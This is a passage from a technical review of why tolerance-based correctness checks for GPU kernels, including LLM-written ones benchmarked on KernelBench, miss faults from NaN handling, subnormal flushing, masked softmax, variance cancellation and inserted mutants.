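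- Rescaling. An intermediate of 10^-39 multiplied by 10^38 should give 0.1. After flushing, it gives 0.

*Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) reports such a chain in myocyte, a program from a widely used GPU benchmark collection. Compiled normally, myocyte produced single-precision subnormals at eight places and no single-precision divisions by zero. With `--use_fast_math`, the subnormals disappeared and six divisions by zero appeared. In one case, a subnormal disappeared at line 776 of the source and an infinity appeared at line 777. This shows that flushing can turn tiny values into infinite ones in real code, though Li and colleagues leave open how much it affects the program's results.

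### How a kernel loses a NaN

Allred and colleagues distinguish operations that generate a NaN, propagate it, or kill it. Ordinary arithmetic propagates NaN; for example, NaN + 1 and NaN × 2 are both NaN. Comparisons often kill it, because `<`, `>`, `<=` and `>=` all return false when either side is NaN.

ReLU is a good example because programmers can write it in several ways that agree on every ordinary number:

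| Implementation | x = −2 | x = 3 | x = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > 0 ? x : 0` | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| `x < 0 ? 0 : x` | 0 | 3 | NaN |
| `fmaxf(x, 0)` | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hardware maximum with NaN propagation | 0 | 3 | NaN |
| PyTorch's `relu` | 0 | 3 | NaN |

In the first row, NaN > 0 is false, so the expression returns 0. In the second, NaN < 0 is also false, but the false branch returns x. The third uses a maximum function that ignores NaN. NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf* documentation describes this as treating NaN as missing data.

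IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, includes both treatments of NaN. The 2008 version defines `maxNum`, which returns the number when the other argument is an ordinary ("quiet") NaN. The 2019 version has two families of operations, one with `maximum`, which returns NaN if either argument is NaN, and one with `maximumNumber`, which returns the number if only one argument is NaN. Microchip's *Minimum and Maximum Functions* documents a processor with instructions for both.

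The definition of `maxNum` also has a flaw for signaling NaNs, a rarer kind meant to raise an exception when used. An operation on one gives a quiet NaN, which the next `maxNum` discards. The maximum of 1, a signaling NaN and 2 is therefore 2 if the first two are combined first, but 1 if the last two are. *minNum maxNum Removal Demotion v3* discusses this dependence on grouping, which is awkward for a GPU that combines partial results in no fixed order.

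On NVIDIA GPUs, developers have to explicitly enable NaN propagation in minimum and maximum operations. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 7.0* adds a `.NaN` modifier to the minimum and maximum instructions. Triton's element-wise maximum has a `propagate_nan` option, which is off by default. A straightforward Triton ReLU can therefore give a different result from PyTorch's on NaN inputs even though its arithmetic is correct.

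Hand-written maximums can be worse, because their result may depend on argument order. *Array Programming on GPUs* (Li, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) discusses the common C macro that returns x if x >= y and y otherwise. This macro returns 3.14 when called with (NaN, 3.14) but NaN when called with (3.14, NaN).

A NaN in a list can make a loop return the wrong maximum. Allred and colleagues give a loop that replaces the current maximum whenever the next element is *not* less than or equal to it. On the list 1, 5, NaN, 4, the maximum goes from 1 to 5. Then NaN replaces 5 because NaN <= 5 is false, and 4 replaces NaN because 4 <= NaN is also false. The loop returns 4, although the list contains 5. A softmax kernel that used this loop could subtract too small a maximum and cause the overflow that the subtraction is meant to prevent.

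A NaN can also make a program take the wrong branch. In a differential-equation solver that Allred and colleagues tested, a NaN made a loop condition permanently false, so the inner loop did no work and the outer loop never finished. The bug was fairly harmless because the solver had already detected the NaN and was trying to stop.

Normal random inputs contain no NaN, so the standard check tests none of this behaviour. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* found that a lost NaN or infinity was the most common defect in kernels that had already passed. Whether it is a fault, though, depends on what the kernel's users expect.

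### Infinity in masked softmax

Infinity is sometimes an ordinary input. Attention kernels often exclude a position by setting its score to −∞, since e^(−∞) is 0. For the row (1, 2, −∞), softmax returns about (0.27, 0.73, 0).

If the mask excludes every position in a softmax row, the row maximum is −∞, and subtracting it gives −∞ − (−∞) = NaN for the whole row. Without the subtraction, the exponentials are all zero and the kernel computes 0/0, which is also NaN.

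Implementations return different values for a softmax row in which every entry is masked. PyTorch's ordinary softmax returns NaN, while some attention kernels return zeros. A kernel that masks with a large negative number such as −10,000 instead of −∞ returns 1/n for each of the n entries, because their scores are all equal. The number must also suit the format, since −10^9 works in fp32 but becomes −∞ in fp16. Softmax is mathematically undefined for a fully masked row, so the test has to specify which output is correct.

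Fused attention kernels can return NaN even when the correct answer is finite. They process each row of scores in blocks and keep a running maximum m, which starts at −∞. For each block, the kernel updates the maximum to m′ and multiplies the sum so far by e^(m − m′). If the mask excludes the whole first block, m′ is still −∞, so the exponent is −∞ − (−∞) and the factor is NaN. The sum then stays NaN even if later blocks contain valid scores. The kernel needs a special case to prevent this.

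Common test data almost never reaches that case. An ordinary causal mask lets every position attend to itself and earlier positions, so the first block always contains a valid score. A random mask that hides each position with probability one half hides a whole block of 128 with probability 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39. But left-padded sequences, in which the padding comes first, routinely produce fully masked blocks.

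Compiler options can remove special-case code that a developer has written. GCC's `-ffinite-math-only`, part of `-ffast-math`, lets the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. It can then replace x − x with 0 (kristerw's example), although the true result is NaN when x is NaN or infinite. It can also treat `isnan(x)` as always false and delete the code that depends on it.

The similarly named nvcc option, `-use_fast_math`, doesn't make this assumption. *Optimisation flags*, a documentation page for SCALE, another compiler for CUDA programs, lists the option's documented effects as less precise functions, division and square roots, flushing subnormals to zero, and fused multiply-adds. SCALE offers the more aggressive `-ffast-math` separately. A guard that works under nvcc's fast-math option may therefore stop working when someone compiles the same kernel with another compiler's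 similar-looking flag.

### What the comparison does with non-finite values

Even with the right inputs, the comparison can give the wrong verdict. A programmer can write the tolerance test in two ways: accept an element if the error |o − r| is at most the allowance, or reject it if the error exceeds the allowance. For ordinary numbers the two are equivalent, but for non-finite values they aren't:

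| Output o | Reference r | Accept if error ≤ allowance | Reject if error > allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | NaN | rejects | accepts |
| 5 | NaN | rejects | accepts |
| NaN | 5 | rejects | accepts |
| ∞ | ∞ | rejects | accepts |
| 5 | ∞ | accepts | accepts |
| ∞ | 5 | rejects | rejects |

The second form accepts a kernel that returns only NaN. This mistake is easy to make in a script that computes the largest error and fails the kernel if that error exceeds a threshold, because the largest error is NaN and NaN is not greater than the threshold. If the script uses a maximum that ignores NaN, it may even report a small error.

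In the fifth row, both forms wrongly accept any finite output. When the reference is infinite and rtol is positive, the error and the allowance are both infinite, and ∞ ≤ ∞ is true.

PyTorch's `allclose` accepts equal infinities and rejects a finite number compared with an infinite one. By default it also rejects two NaNs in the same position, so an exact copy of the reference fails if the reference returns NaN. Setting `equal_nan=True` makes it accept matching NaNs. KernelBench uses `allclose`, so under the default setting no kernel could pass a problem whose reference returned NaN.

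Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first running the reference on each of their input sets and dropping any that give NaN, infinity or an error. They dropped only 2 of 1,000 combinations of problem and input set. This prevents false alarms, but the check never tests how a kernel behaves when the reference overflows. Shi's method returns "inconclusive" when it can't rule out overflow, so the tester at least knows that something remains unchecked.

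*A Contract-Grade Verifier* includes a test that places NaN and both infinities at known positions in the input. The kernel's output must have non-finite values in the same places as the reference, with the same signs. The numerical comparison skips elements where both outputs are non-finite. A separate test checks whether the kernel flushes subnormals when the reference does. Neither test uses a tolerance, so a loose atol can't hide a failure.

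### Detecting exceptions inside a kernel

Comparing outputs can't reveal an infinity or NaN that occurs during the computation but doesn't reach the output. Floating-point exception detectors check the intermediate results. Since NVIDIA's hardware doesn't report exceptions, these tools insert instructions that check the values.

*FPChecker* (2019) describes the first such tool for GPU programs. The tool adds its checks while clang compiles the kernel, and reports the line of code where an exception occurs. It needs source code that clang can compile, so it can't check NVIDIA's closed libraries or, in practice, many programs built with nvcc.

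GPU-FPX, built by Li, Laguna and colleagues, works on compiled machine code instead. Its detector checks the result of each floating-point instruction and reports NaNs, infinities, subnormals and divisions by zero, with their location and number format. It reports each combination of exception type, location and format only once, to avoid sending large amounts of data from the GPU to the CPU. Its slower analyzer also inspects the inputs of each instruction. It can show where an exceptional value appeared, how it spread and where it disappeared, including in comparisons and in minimum and maximum instructions.

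Li, Laguna and colleagues ran the detector on 151 programs, using the test data supplied with them, and found potentially meaningful exceptions in 26. Their table lists a NaN, an infinity or a division by zero for 12 of these, and only subnormals for the other 14.

The later work by Li, Baranowski and colleagues includes a case where the input caused the exceptions. A recurrent-network example kept producing NaN, and the detector reported two NaNs, an infinity, two subnormals and a division by zero in single precision. The analyzer showed that the inputs of a matrix product already contained a NaN. The script had allocated an array without initializing it, so the array held whatever was in memory. Filling it with standard normal numbers made the exceptions disappear.

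They also report a NaN inside a PyTorch-based data compressor and write that the final output contained no NaN or infinity, which would make this a striking example of a hidden exception. However, the script they print checks the *input* array for non-finite values, not the decompressed output. The evidence that the output was clean is therefore weak, though the detector's report of an internal NaN still stands.

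Full instrumentation raised the running time of a fast matrix-product kernel from 4.9 milliseconds to 2.99 seconds, a slowdown of about 610 times. Checking only one call in 50 reduced the slowdown to about 63 times. That is still too slow for routine use in a large application, but three seconds is acceptable for a one-off test of a single kernel.

A detector also catches only the exceptions that the test inputs trigger. Li, Baranowski and colleagues tested a small compressor that ran without exceptions on simple data. When they gave it values from the whole fp32 range, a reciprocal became infinite and the next instruction produced NaN.

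*Finding Inputs that Trigger Floating-Point Exceptions in GPUs via Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes Xscope, a tool that searches for such inputs without needing the source code. It tries some inputs, builds a statistical model of the results and uses the model to choose what to try next. Xscope found inputs that triggered exceptions in about 72% of the functions tested, which came from NVIDIA's mathematics library and ten scientific programs. Many of these exceptions may be correct behaviour (e^1000 should overflow, for example), so a developer still has to compare the output with a reference to identify the faults.

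## Catastrophic cancellation and errors hidden by the tolerance

Catastrophic cancellation leaves an ordinary finite number with few correct digits, so an exception detector doesn't flag it. Overflow, by contrast, often leaves an infinity or a NaN in the output that a tester can look for.

Cancellation happens when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that already contain rounding errors. The subtraction itself is usually exact, but it removes the leading digits the numbers share, so the earlier errors make up much of what remains. For example, a program that keeps five significant digits rounds 1.23456 to 1.2346 and 1.23444 to 1.2344. Both are accurate to about 0.003%, but their difference is 0.0002 instead of 0.00012, an error of 67%.

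The condition number of a sum measures how much the sum can magnify the relative errors of its terms:

κ = Σ|terms| / |Σ terms|

If each term has a relative error of at most u, the resulting relative error in the sum is at most κu. When all terms have the same sign, κ is 1. A subtraction is a sum with one negative term, so in the example κ is 2.469/0.00012, or about 20,600. Because κ depends on the data, the same code can be accurate on one input and very inaccurate on another.

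### Computing a variance in fp32

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of each row and divides by √(variance + ε). The constant ε, often 10^-5, prevents division by zero. GroupNorm and InstanceNorm do the same for other groups of elements. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and a little algebra turns it into

variance = E[x²] − E[x]²

where E stands for the mean over the row. For a row of 4,096 standard normal numbers, E[x²] is about 1 and E[x]² about 0.0002. κ is therefore about 1.0005, and the subtraction costs practically no accuracy.

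For a row with mean 10,000 and variance 1, E[x²] is 100,000,001 and E[x]² is 100,000,000. Neighbouring fp32 numbers of this size are 8 apart, so both round to 100,000,000 and the computed variance is 0. Rounding errors in the long sums can also push either value to another fp32 number, making the computed variance 8, −8 or a larger multiple of 8. A variance of 0 makes the normalized outputs 316 times too large, 8 makes them about a third of the right size, and −8 makes them NaN. A fused multiply-add avoids rounding the square but doesn't help, because rounding the mean can shift the square by up to 9.8.

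*Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020) recalls an old rule that students should never compute a variance in single precision, and notes that the problem often surfaces only when the program takes the square root of a negative variance. *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on click prediction, reports that its earlier code computed a variance as a difference of products and returned negative values. The researchers lost four training runs before they found the cause.

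Other methods avoid the problem without a wider format. For the two-element row (9,999, 10,001), whose mean is 10,000 and variance 1, fp32 gives these results:

- One-pass formula. The squares are 99,980,001 and 100,020,001, which round to 99,980,000 and 100,020,000. Their mean equals the square of the mean, so the result is 0.
- Two-pass method. The first pass finds the mean, 10,000. The second averages the squared deviations, ((−1)² + 1²)/2 = 1.
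- Welford's method. A single pass updates a running mean and a running sum of squared deviations. After the first element these are 9,999 and 0. The second element is 2 above the running mean, which moves up by 2/2 to 10,000. The sum grows by 2 × (10,001 − 10,000) = 2, and the variance is 2/2 = 1.
- Shifted one-pass formula. *Accurate and consistent calculation of the mean and variance in Monte-Carlo simulations* (2022) subtracts the first element from all the others before applying the formula. The row becomes (0, 2) and the result is 2 − 1² = 1. This works if the first element is reasonably close to the mean, so an outlier in that position can bring the problem back.

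The two-pass method is often more accurate than Welford's method. *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation* (2024) added large offsets to standard normal data and compared several methods with a 50-digit reference. In double precision, the two-pass method stayed accurate up to an offset of 10^9. Welford's method lost accuracy at smaller offsets because it rounds its running mean after every element.

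On a GPU, many threads each process part of a row. *Power Transform Revisited* (2025) gives a stable rule for combining their results. If two threads have processed n₁ and n₂ elements, with means m₁ and m₂ and sums of squared deviations s₁ and s₂, the combined sum is

s = s₁ + s₂ + (m₂ − m₁)² × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

None of the three terms can be negative, so they cannot cancel. If each thread holds one element of the example, s is 0 + 0 + 2² × 1/2 = 2, which again gives a variance of 1.

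### Why faster kernels use the unstable formula

When a row is too long to keep on the chip, a two-pass LayerNorm kernel reads it from GPU memory three times, for the mean, the variance and the normalization, and then writes the result. The one-pass formula removes one of the reads, which cuts the running time by up to a quarter if memory traffic is the bottleneck. When the row fits on the chip, the second pass takes little extra time, so the saving mostly disappears.

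Models that write kernels often use the one-pass formula. It appears in the LayerNorm code of a speed-optimized kernel in *Aster* (2026) and of a machine-written kernel in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025). The fastest LayerNorm kernel in *optimize_anything* (2026), 3.32 times as fast as PyTorch's, also accumulates the sum and the sum of squares in the same loop.

Zhang and colleagues attribute a failure in a GroupNorm kernel by GPT-5.5 to cancellation in the variance formula E[x²] − E[x]². The kernel's error was below 10^-4 on uniform inputs, but the largest error rose to 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and to 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01. The kernel is clearly wrong, but cancellation is a doubtful explanation. Multiplying a row by 3 multiplies E[x²], E[x]² and the variance by 9, so κ stays the same. This kernel applies a nonlinear function and adds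 a bias before normalizing, so rescaling its inputs can change κ somewhat. But for cancellation in fp32 to cause errors this large, the mean would have to be hundreds of standard deviations from zero. Another fault in the same kernel seems at least as likely to be the cause.

Another GPT-5.5 kernel in the same paper computes its variance with the same formula, and the paper presents that kernel as a successful optimization, 1.70 times as fast as PyTorch in bf16.

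### The logarithm of a softmax

Taking the logarithm of a stored softmax probability p fails if p has underflowed to zero, as in the cross-entropy example above. It also loses accuracy if p is close to 1, because log p is then almost equal to p − 1 and the leading digits cancel as they would in a subtraction. The logarithm multiplies the relative error of p by 1/|log p|.

For the scores 0 and −7, softmax gives a first probability of 0.999089, whose logarithm is −0.000911. If the kernel stores its output in bf16, the probability rounds to 1 and the logarithm is 0. If it stores the output in fp16, the logarithm is −0.000977, about 7% off. A kernel that computes the logarithm directly from the scores in fp32, as −log(1 + e^-7), gets −0.000911.

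In fp32, even this direct formula returns 0 once the gap between the scores reaches about 17, because 1 + e^-17 rounds to 1. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses a version that keeps the largest term separate. That version sums the other exponentials to get s and evaluates log(1 + s) with a function that stays accurate when s is tiny.

The standard check is unlikely to detect the bf16 error, because an absolute error of 0.0009 passes with an atol of 10^-2 or 10^-3. Random scores also rarely produce the error. In a row of 1,000 standard normal scores, the largest probability is typically about 1.5%, and its logarithm is about −4.2. Taking the logarithm of a probability that small reduces the relative error.

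### How often developers have fixed such formulas

*DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022) searched the histories of PyTorch and TensorFlow for code changes related to numerical stability and found 252. Of these, 34.1% concerned loss of precision alone and 46.8% overflow alone. Developers rewrote a formula in 63 cases and switched to a different algorithm in 43.

These numbers count past repairs in two libraries, so they don't show how much unstable code remained. The search terms also affected the shares. They included "precision" for PyTorch but not for TensorFlow, where they included "overflow" and "underflow", so the study probably undercounts precision problems. Only 22 of the changes involved CUDA code.

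One of the patterns they list concerns log-softmax. The unstable version subtracts (max + log y) from x, where y is the sum of the shifted exponentials. The stable version subtracts max first, then log y. For two scores of 10,000, the correct result for each is −log 2, or about −0.693147. In fp32, the sum 10,000 + log 2 is rounded to a multiple of about 0.001, so the unstable version returns −0.693359.

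Their table lists Welford's method as recommended for the variance and the two-pass method as unstable. The "unstable" label is misleading, because the two-pass method works on the data where the one-pass formula fails.

In another of their examples, an unstable cosine similarity returned 1.0000002 for two nearly parallel vectors, although a cosine can't exceed 1. The error of 2 × 10^-7 would pass any tolerance discussed so far, but a program that then computed the angle would get NaN.

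In 14 of the 252 changes, developers relaxed a test's tolerance, and in 12 they ignored a test or an exception. Relaxing a tolerance can be right if the old one rejected correct code. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries up to October 2026 and estimated that changes relaxing a tolerance outnumbered those tightening one by about 2.5 to 1.

### Why standard normal rows are easy to normalize

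According to *BETULA* (2020), a paper on clustering, the one-pass formula is safe only when E[x]² is much smaller than E[x²]. Zero-mean data meet that condition almost perfectly. The table shows how κ grows as the mean moves away from zero, with κu as a rough guide to the possible error in fp32.

| Distance of the mean from zero, in standard deviations | κ | κu in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard normal) | 1 | 6 × 10^-8 |
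| 1.7 (uniform between 0 and 1) | 7 | 4 × 10^-7 |
| 100 | 20,001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 12% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 1,200% |

A small relative error in the variance causes a relative error about half as large in the normalized output. By this estimate, the mean must be roughly 600 standard deviations from zero before a typical output fails a check with both tolerances at 10^-2. Neither of the usual random inputs has a mean nearly that many standard deviations from zero.

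A tester who adds an offset to expose cancellation should use fp32 inputs. Near 10,000, bf16 numbers are 64 apart, so a row with a standard deviation of 1 becomes constant before the kernel reads it.

Standard normal data are also nearly normalized already. In a row of a million such numbers, the mean is typically within 0.001 of 0 and the standard deviation within 0.0007 of 1. A kernel that returns its input unchanged, apart from any learned scale and offset, therefore passes at a tolerance of 10^-2. On the row with mean 10,000, the same kernel would be wrong by about 10,000.

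Test inputs with unit variance also hide mistakes in how a kernel applies ε. Suppose an RMSNorm kernel should divide by √(mean square + ε), with ε = 10^-6, but adds ε after taking the root. When the mean square is 1, the mistake changes the output by about 0.00005%. When the mean square is 10^-6, the kernel multiplies the row by 999 instead of 707. At 10^-12, it multiplies the row by 500,000 instead of 1,000. Shi put this kind of mistake into real kernels and saw the same contrast between ordinary rows and rows with a mean square near ε.

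Correct kernels can also produce large errors on rows with almost no variance. The error analysis in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) contains the factor 1/√(variance + ε), which magnifies any error in subtracting the mean. With ε = 10^-5, that factor can reach 316. For a constant row with a value near 10,000, the correct output is 0 everywhere. If rounding puts the computed mean one fp32 step too high, every deviation is −0.00098, and a two-pass kernel returns about −0.3. Another correct kernel that adds the elements in a different order may return exactly 0.

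The one-pass formula can fail on much smaller numbers. For a constant row near 100, one rounding step in E[x²] can make the computed variance −0.001. Adding an ε of 10^-5 leaves it negative, so the output is NaN.

### A wrong sign inside the tolerance

A kernel can also use a wrong formula whose results are almost right. Vu and Tan found such a fault in the InstanceNorm kernel of FlagGems, a library of GPU kernels. The kernel stores r = 1/√(variance + ε) and later recovers the variance from r. It should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, which equals variance + 2ε, and uses the result to update a running average of the variance.

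With ε = 10^-5 and a true variance of 1, the recovered value is 1.00002. Even tolerances of 10^-4 allow an error ten times as large. PyTorch's `assert_close` would reject 1.00002, because its fp32 tolerances are an rtol of 1.3 × 10^-6 and an atol of 10^-5. But the running average normally gives each new value a weight of 0.1, so the error after one update is 2 × 10^-6, and the kernel passes that test too.

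The fault matters when the variance is small. If the variance is 10^-5, the running average eventually settles at 3 × 10^-5. A model that later normalizes with this average produces outputs 29% too small.

Vu and Tan warn that the error can compound over millions of training steps and make training fail. The formula gives little reason to expect this, because old values gradually lose weight in a running average, so the error levels off at 2ε. Vu and Tan also write that differential testing cannot detect the fault, which is true for typical inputs and tolerances. But a test would show a relative error of 200% if it used a channel with a variance of 10^-5, started the running average at zero and set atol to zero.

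They put six of their 82 bugs in this class, where the tolerance hides a wrong formula on the inputs tested.

### Why a tighter tolerance doesn't settle the matter

Tightening the tolerance would catch some of these faults. There is room for a stricter test, since the official KernelBench check missed 78.6% of the precision faults that Du and colleagues inserted. But a strict tolerance also rejects correct kernels, because cancellation can make their relative errors arbitrarily large.

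The corrected InstanceNorm formula is an example of catastrophic cancellation. If the variance is 10^-12 and ε is 10^-5, subtracting ε from 1/r² has a condition number κ of about 20 million. In fp32, the rounding error can be larger than the variance, even though the formula is mathematically correct.

It also happens in an ordinary matrix product. In the KernelBench problem with 131,072 standard normal products per output, the absolute values of the products add up to about 83,000, while a typical output has magnitude about 362. Among the 65,536 outputs, the one closest to zero is typically around 0.005. An fp32 loop that adds the products one after another has an error of roughly 0.001 there, about a fifth of the correct value. With both tolerances at 10^-4, the allowance is about 0.0001, so the check would reject a correct kernel. Zhang and colleagues chose 10^-3 for fp32 partly for this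 reason. They expected errors of about 6 × 10^-4 from parallel sums and judged that 10^-4 would bias the selection of kernels.

The absolute tolerance is meant to cover such elements, but how large it must be depends on the input. Shi emulated correct bf16 kernels for the backward pass of RMSNorm, the step that computes gradients, using different orders of addition. Every run passed with atol and rtol at 0.00625 on normally distributed rows, but both tolerances had to be 0.125, 20 times as large, on rows with a mean square close to ε. A tolerance wide enough for those rows would hide many faults on normally distributed ones.

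Shi also ran correct kernels on rows of standard normal numbers shifted by 1,000. Five ways of setting tolerances, including the libraries' own values and ones tuned on earlier runs, rejected between 13% and 39% of the runs, pooled across all the operations tested, not only normalization. An error bound computed separately for each input can avoid this trade-off because it can grow with Σ|terms| where cancellation occurs and stay narrow elsewhere.

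## Experiments with deliberately inserted faults

The individual faults described so far show that the standard check can miss a fault, but not what share of faults it misses. Mutation analysis, which software engineers have used since the 1970s, estimates that share. A program copies a correct kernel many times and makes one small change to each copy, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and a test kills a mutant by rejecting it. The fraction of mutants that a test kills measures the test's sensitivity.

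### Why numerical kernels complicate the method

Some changes do not affect the output. For example, if a mutant consistently renumbers the groups of threads, each group does another group's work and the result is the same. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so counting it makes every test look worse than it is. Other mutants contain real faults that comparing outputs cannot detect, such as a write past the end of an array that lands in unused memory. Du and colleagues therefore count a mutant only if they have a witness, a valid input on which it demonstrably fails.

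Because of the tolerance, whether a mutant passes depends on the size of the correct output as well as the size of the error. For a softmax over d uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the largest outputs are about 1.58/d. Once d exceeds about 160, every correct output is below 0.0101, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes with both tolerances at 10^-2. Du and colleagues measured the largest relative error that can pass the check at 39% for d = 64 and about 250,000% for KernelBench's own softmax problem, where d is 393,216. Log-softmax needs nearly the same code, but its outputs in that problem are around −13. Because of the tolerance, 28 softmax mutants went undetected, compared with only 9 log-softmax mutants.

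Larger inputs would expose more faults, but they can also make the check reject a correct kernel. For sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, this happened when Du and colleagues scaled the inputs by more than about 300. As in the large matrix product discussed earlier, the rounding errors grow with the inputs, but the allowance stays small where the terms nearly cancel. Inputs that all have the same sign can be far larger because the output and the allowance grow with the error. Du and colleagues first run the correct kernel on every test input and discard any input on which it fails.

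Compiling thousands of mutants is also slow with PyTorch's usual method, which takes about 200 seconds per kernel, or 24 days for the 10,303 mutants in this study. NVIDIA's runtime compiler takes 84 milliseconds per kernel, or about 14 minutes in all.

### What KernelBench's official check misses

PyTorch's reference implementations call closed NVIDIA libraries, so there is no source code to alter. Du and colleagues therefore had a language model write a plain CUDA version for each of 188 KernelBench problems and kept the versions that agreed with the reference. They then applied 124 rules, each of which replaces a particular code pattern. Of the 10,303 resulting mutants, 1,594 didn't compile, and 456 were duplicates or equivalent to the original. They found witnesses for 7,384 of the remaining 8,253.

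The official check caught 6,136 of these and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The true miss rate could be as high as 25.7%, because some or all of the 869 mutants without a witness may be real faults. The check misses about 10% of the faults in the median problem, but between 40% and 73% in some problems with transposed convolutions or long reductions.

| Family | Example of a change | Mutants with a witness | Missed | Number missed (approx.) |
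|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `+` becomes `-` | 3,349 | 8.7% | 291 |
| Indexing | two array axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% | 108 |
| Semantic | maximum becomes minimum | 858 | 14.9% | 128 |
| Boundary | last step of a loop skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% | 397 |
| Synchronization | barrier between threads removed | 400 | 27.8% | 111 |
| Precision | result stored in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% | 213 |

The families add up to 7,362 mutants instead of 7,384, one of several small inconsistencies in the paper. They don't affect the overall picture.

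Random numbers exercise nearly all of a kernel's arithmetic, which explains the low miss rate in the first row. Boundary faults cause the most misses. Some affect only the elements left over when an array doesn't divide evenly into blocks, and most of the official shapes divide evenly. Others drop one term from a long sum. With KernelBench's uniform inputs, a sum of 1,000 products is about 250 and the check allows an error of about 2.5, but the missing product is at most 1, so the mutant always passes.

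Standard normal inputs would expose that mutant. Their products have mixed signs, so the sum is typically about 32 in magnitude and close to zero for some outputs, where the allowance is only 0.01. They would also expose a deleted ReLU. The 16.9% therefore applies to KernelBench's own input functions. A check with normal inputs would miss a different set of faults, and probably fewer of these two kinds.

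Synchronization faults involve barriers, instructions that make threads wait for each other before they read shared results. Without the barrier, a thread may read a value before another thread has updated it. Often the update still finishes in time. Even when it doesn't, the outdated value may be a partial sum of similar random numbers, and so close to the correct one. Inputs that alternate between blocks of high and low values make these errors visible.

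The 78.6% miss rate for precision faults needs more caution because most of it comes from one rule, which rounds a result to fp16 before storing it. That rule produced 183 of the 271 mutants, and the check missed 169 of those and about half of the other 88. Rounding to fp16 causes a relative error of at most 0.05% for normal numbers, a twentieth of what the check allows. A test at 10^-2 can therefore kill such a mutant only if the result exceeds fp16's limit of 65,504 or a later step magnifies the rounding error. On ordinary inputs, the mutant is a lower-precision kernel, which KernelBench's loose tolerance is meant to permit. The fault is still real for users whose outputs can be large.

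Du and colleagues also inserted faults into 48 whole networks. The check missed 17.3% of the 8,519 faults with a witness, almost the same rate as before. They searched less thoroughly for witnesses here, so the 17.3% is a lower bound. If every distinct mutant counted as a fault, the rate would be 43.0%. Faults are especially hard to detect in long chains of similar layers. About 90% of the mutants of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, passed the check, compared with only 11% for ResNet-18, which has many normalization steps and branches.

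The experiments left out two networks because the PyTorch reference was too inaccurate. In one of them, the fp32 reference differed from its fp64 evaluation by up to 0.74, and the difference exceeded the tolerance at 9,379 positions. A candidate more accurate than the reference could therefore fail.

### Choosing inputs with the mutants

Researchers can also use a collection of mutants to measure proposed improvements to the check. The hardened check by Zhang and colleagues killed 8.5 percentage points more mutants than the official one. Du and colleagues attribute 4.0 points of that gain to its scaled and negated inputs and 4.5 to its tighter fp32 tolerance, two effects that Zhang and colleagues had been unable to separate. The hardened check's inputs all keep the original shape, so they can't reach code that runs only when an array doesn't divide evenly into blocks.

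To build better test suites, Du and colleagues recorded which inputs kill which mutants. They picked the input that kills the most mutants, then repeatedly added the one that kills the most of those remaining. Two inputs per problem chosen this way killed 98.0% of the mutants, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. The comparison favors the chosen inputs because it counts only mutants that some recorded input kills, so choosing enough of the recorded inputs would always give a score of 100%.

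A fairer test uses half of each problem's mutants to choose the inputs and the other half to score them. Two inputs then killed 94.8% of the second half, still far more than the official check did. Both halves come from the same kernels, though, so the result doesn't show how well the inputs would work on a kernel with a different structure.

The best pair usually consisted of one ordinary random input and one designed to expose a particular kind of fault. Ninety mutants failed only on ordinary inputs. Designed inputs can miss such faults because, for example, a kernel that reads the wrong position in an array of mostly zeros usually reads another zero.

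Du and colleagues had a language model write the designed inputs and varied the information they gave it. They tested the inputs on 1,154 mutants that had survived every official input. Inputs from a random generator killed 21.6% of these mutants. The model's inputs killed 42.9% when it was told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, 61.0% when it was given the fault families and the safe range of magnitudes, and 57.3% when it was shown the source code of ten actual mutants. Du and colleagues conclude that general categories help the model more than concrete examples. But the model had more attempts per problem when it worked from the categories, which could easily explain the 3.7-point difference.

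### Sarkar's nine faulty kernels

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, makes a much stronger claim from a much smaller sample of 24 kernels. Fifteen are correct, and the other nine contain faults he inserted, modelled on mistakes that language models are known to make. According to Sarkar, all nine faulty kernels pass a comparison with the reference at one fixed shape.

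His own test varies the shape, compares the output with an fp64 reference and uses a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. With 30 cases per kernel and format, it caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. He then added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention and ran all 26 kernels on five types of NVIDIA GPU. The test caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones on each type. The agreement between GPUs is unsurprising, since nearly all the faults are wrong formulas, which give wrong results on any hardware.

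It is believable that the new test catches these faults, but the claim that the standard check misses all nine is not believable, at least for most of them.

The GELU kernel that leaves out the factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct value. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84. With both tolerances at 10^-2, the check allows an error of 0.018, about a 46th of the actual error. On standard normal inputs, 98% of elements would fail. The check would accept the kernel only with a relative tolerance of 100%, or an absolute tolerance larger than the largest correct output in the sample, which is about 3 for a thousand elements.

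Sarkar doesn't state the tolerance of his fixed-shape baseline. His online demonstration describes the baseline as a plain call to `torch.allclose`, and if that call sets no tolerances, PyTorch uses an rtol of 10^-5 and an atol of 10^-8. His tolerance paper lists an absolute tolerance of 10^-4 for GELU in fp32 and, at its loosest, 5 × 10^-2 for any operation. The GELU kernel would fail at all of these tolerances. Sarkar says the kernel passed because the tolerance was larger than the constant error the bug causes, but the error is as large as the output, not constant.

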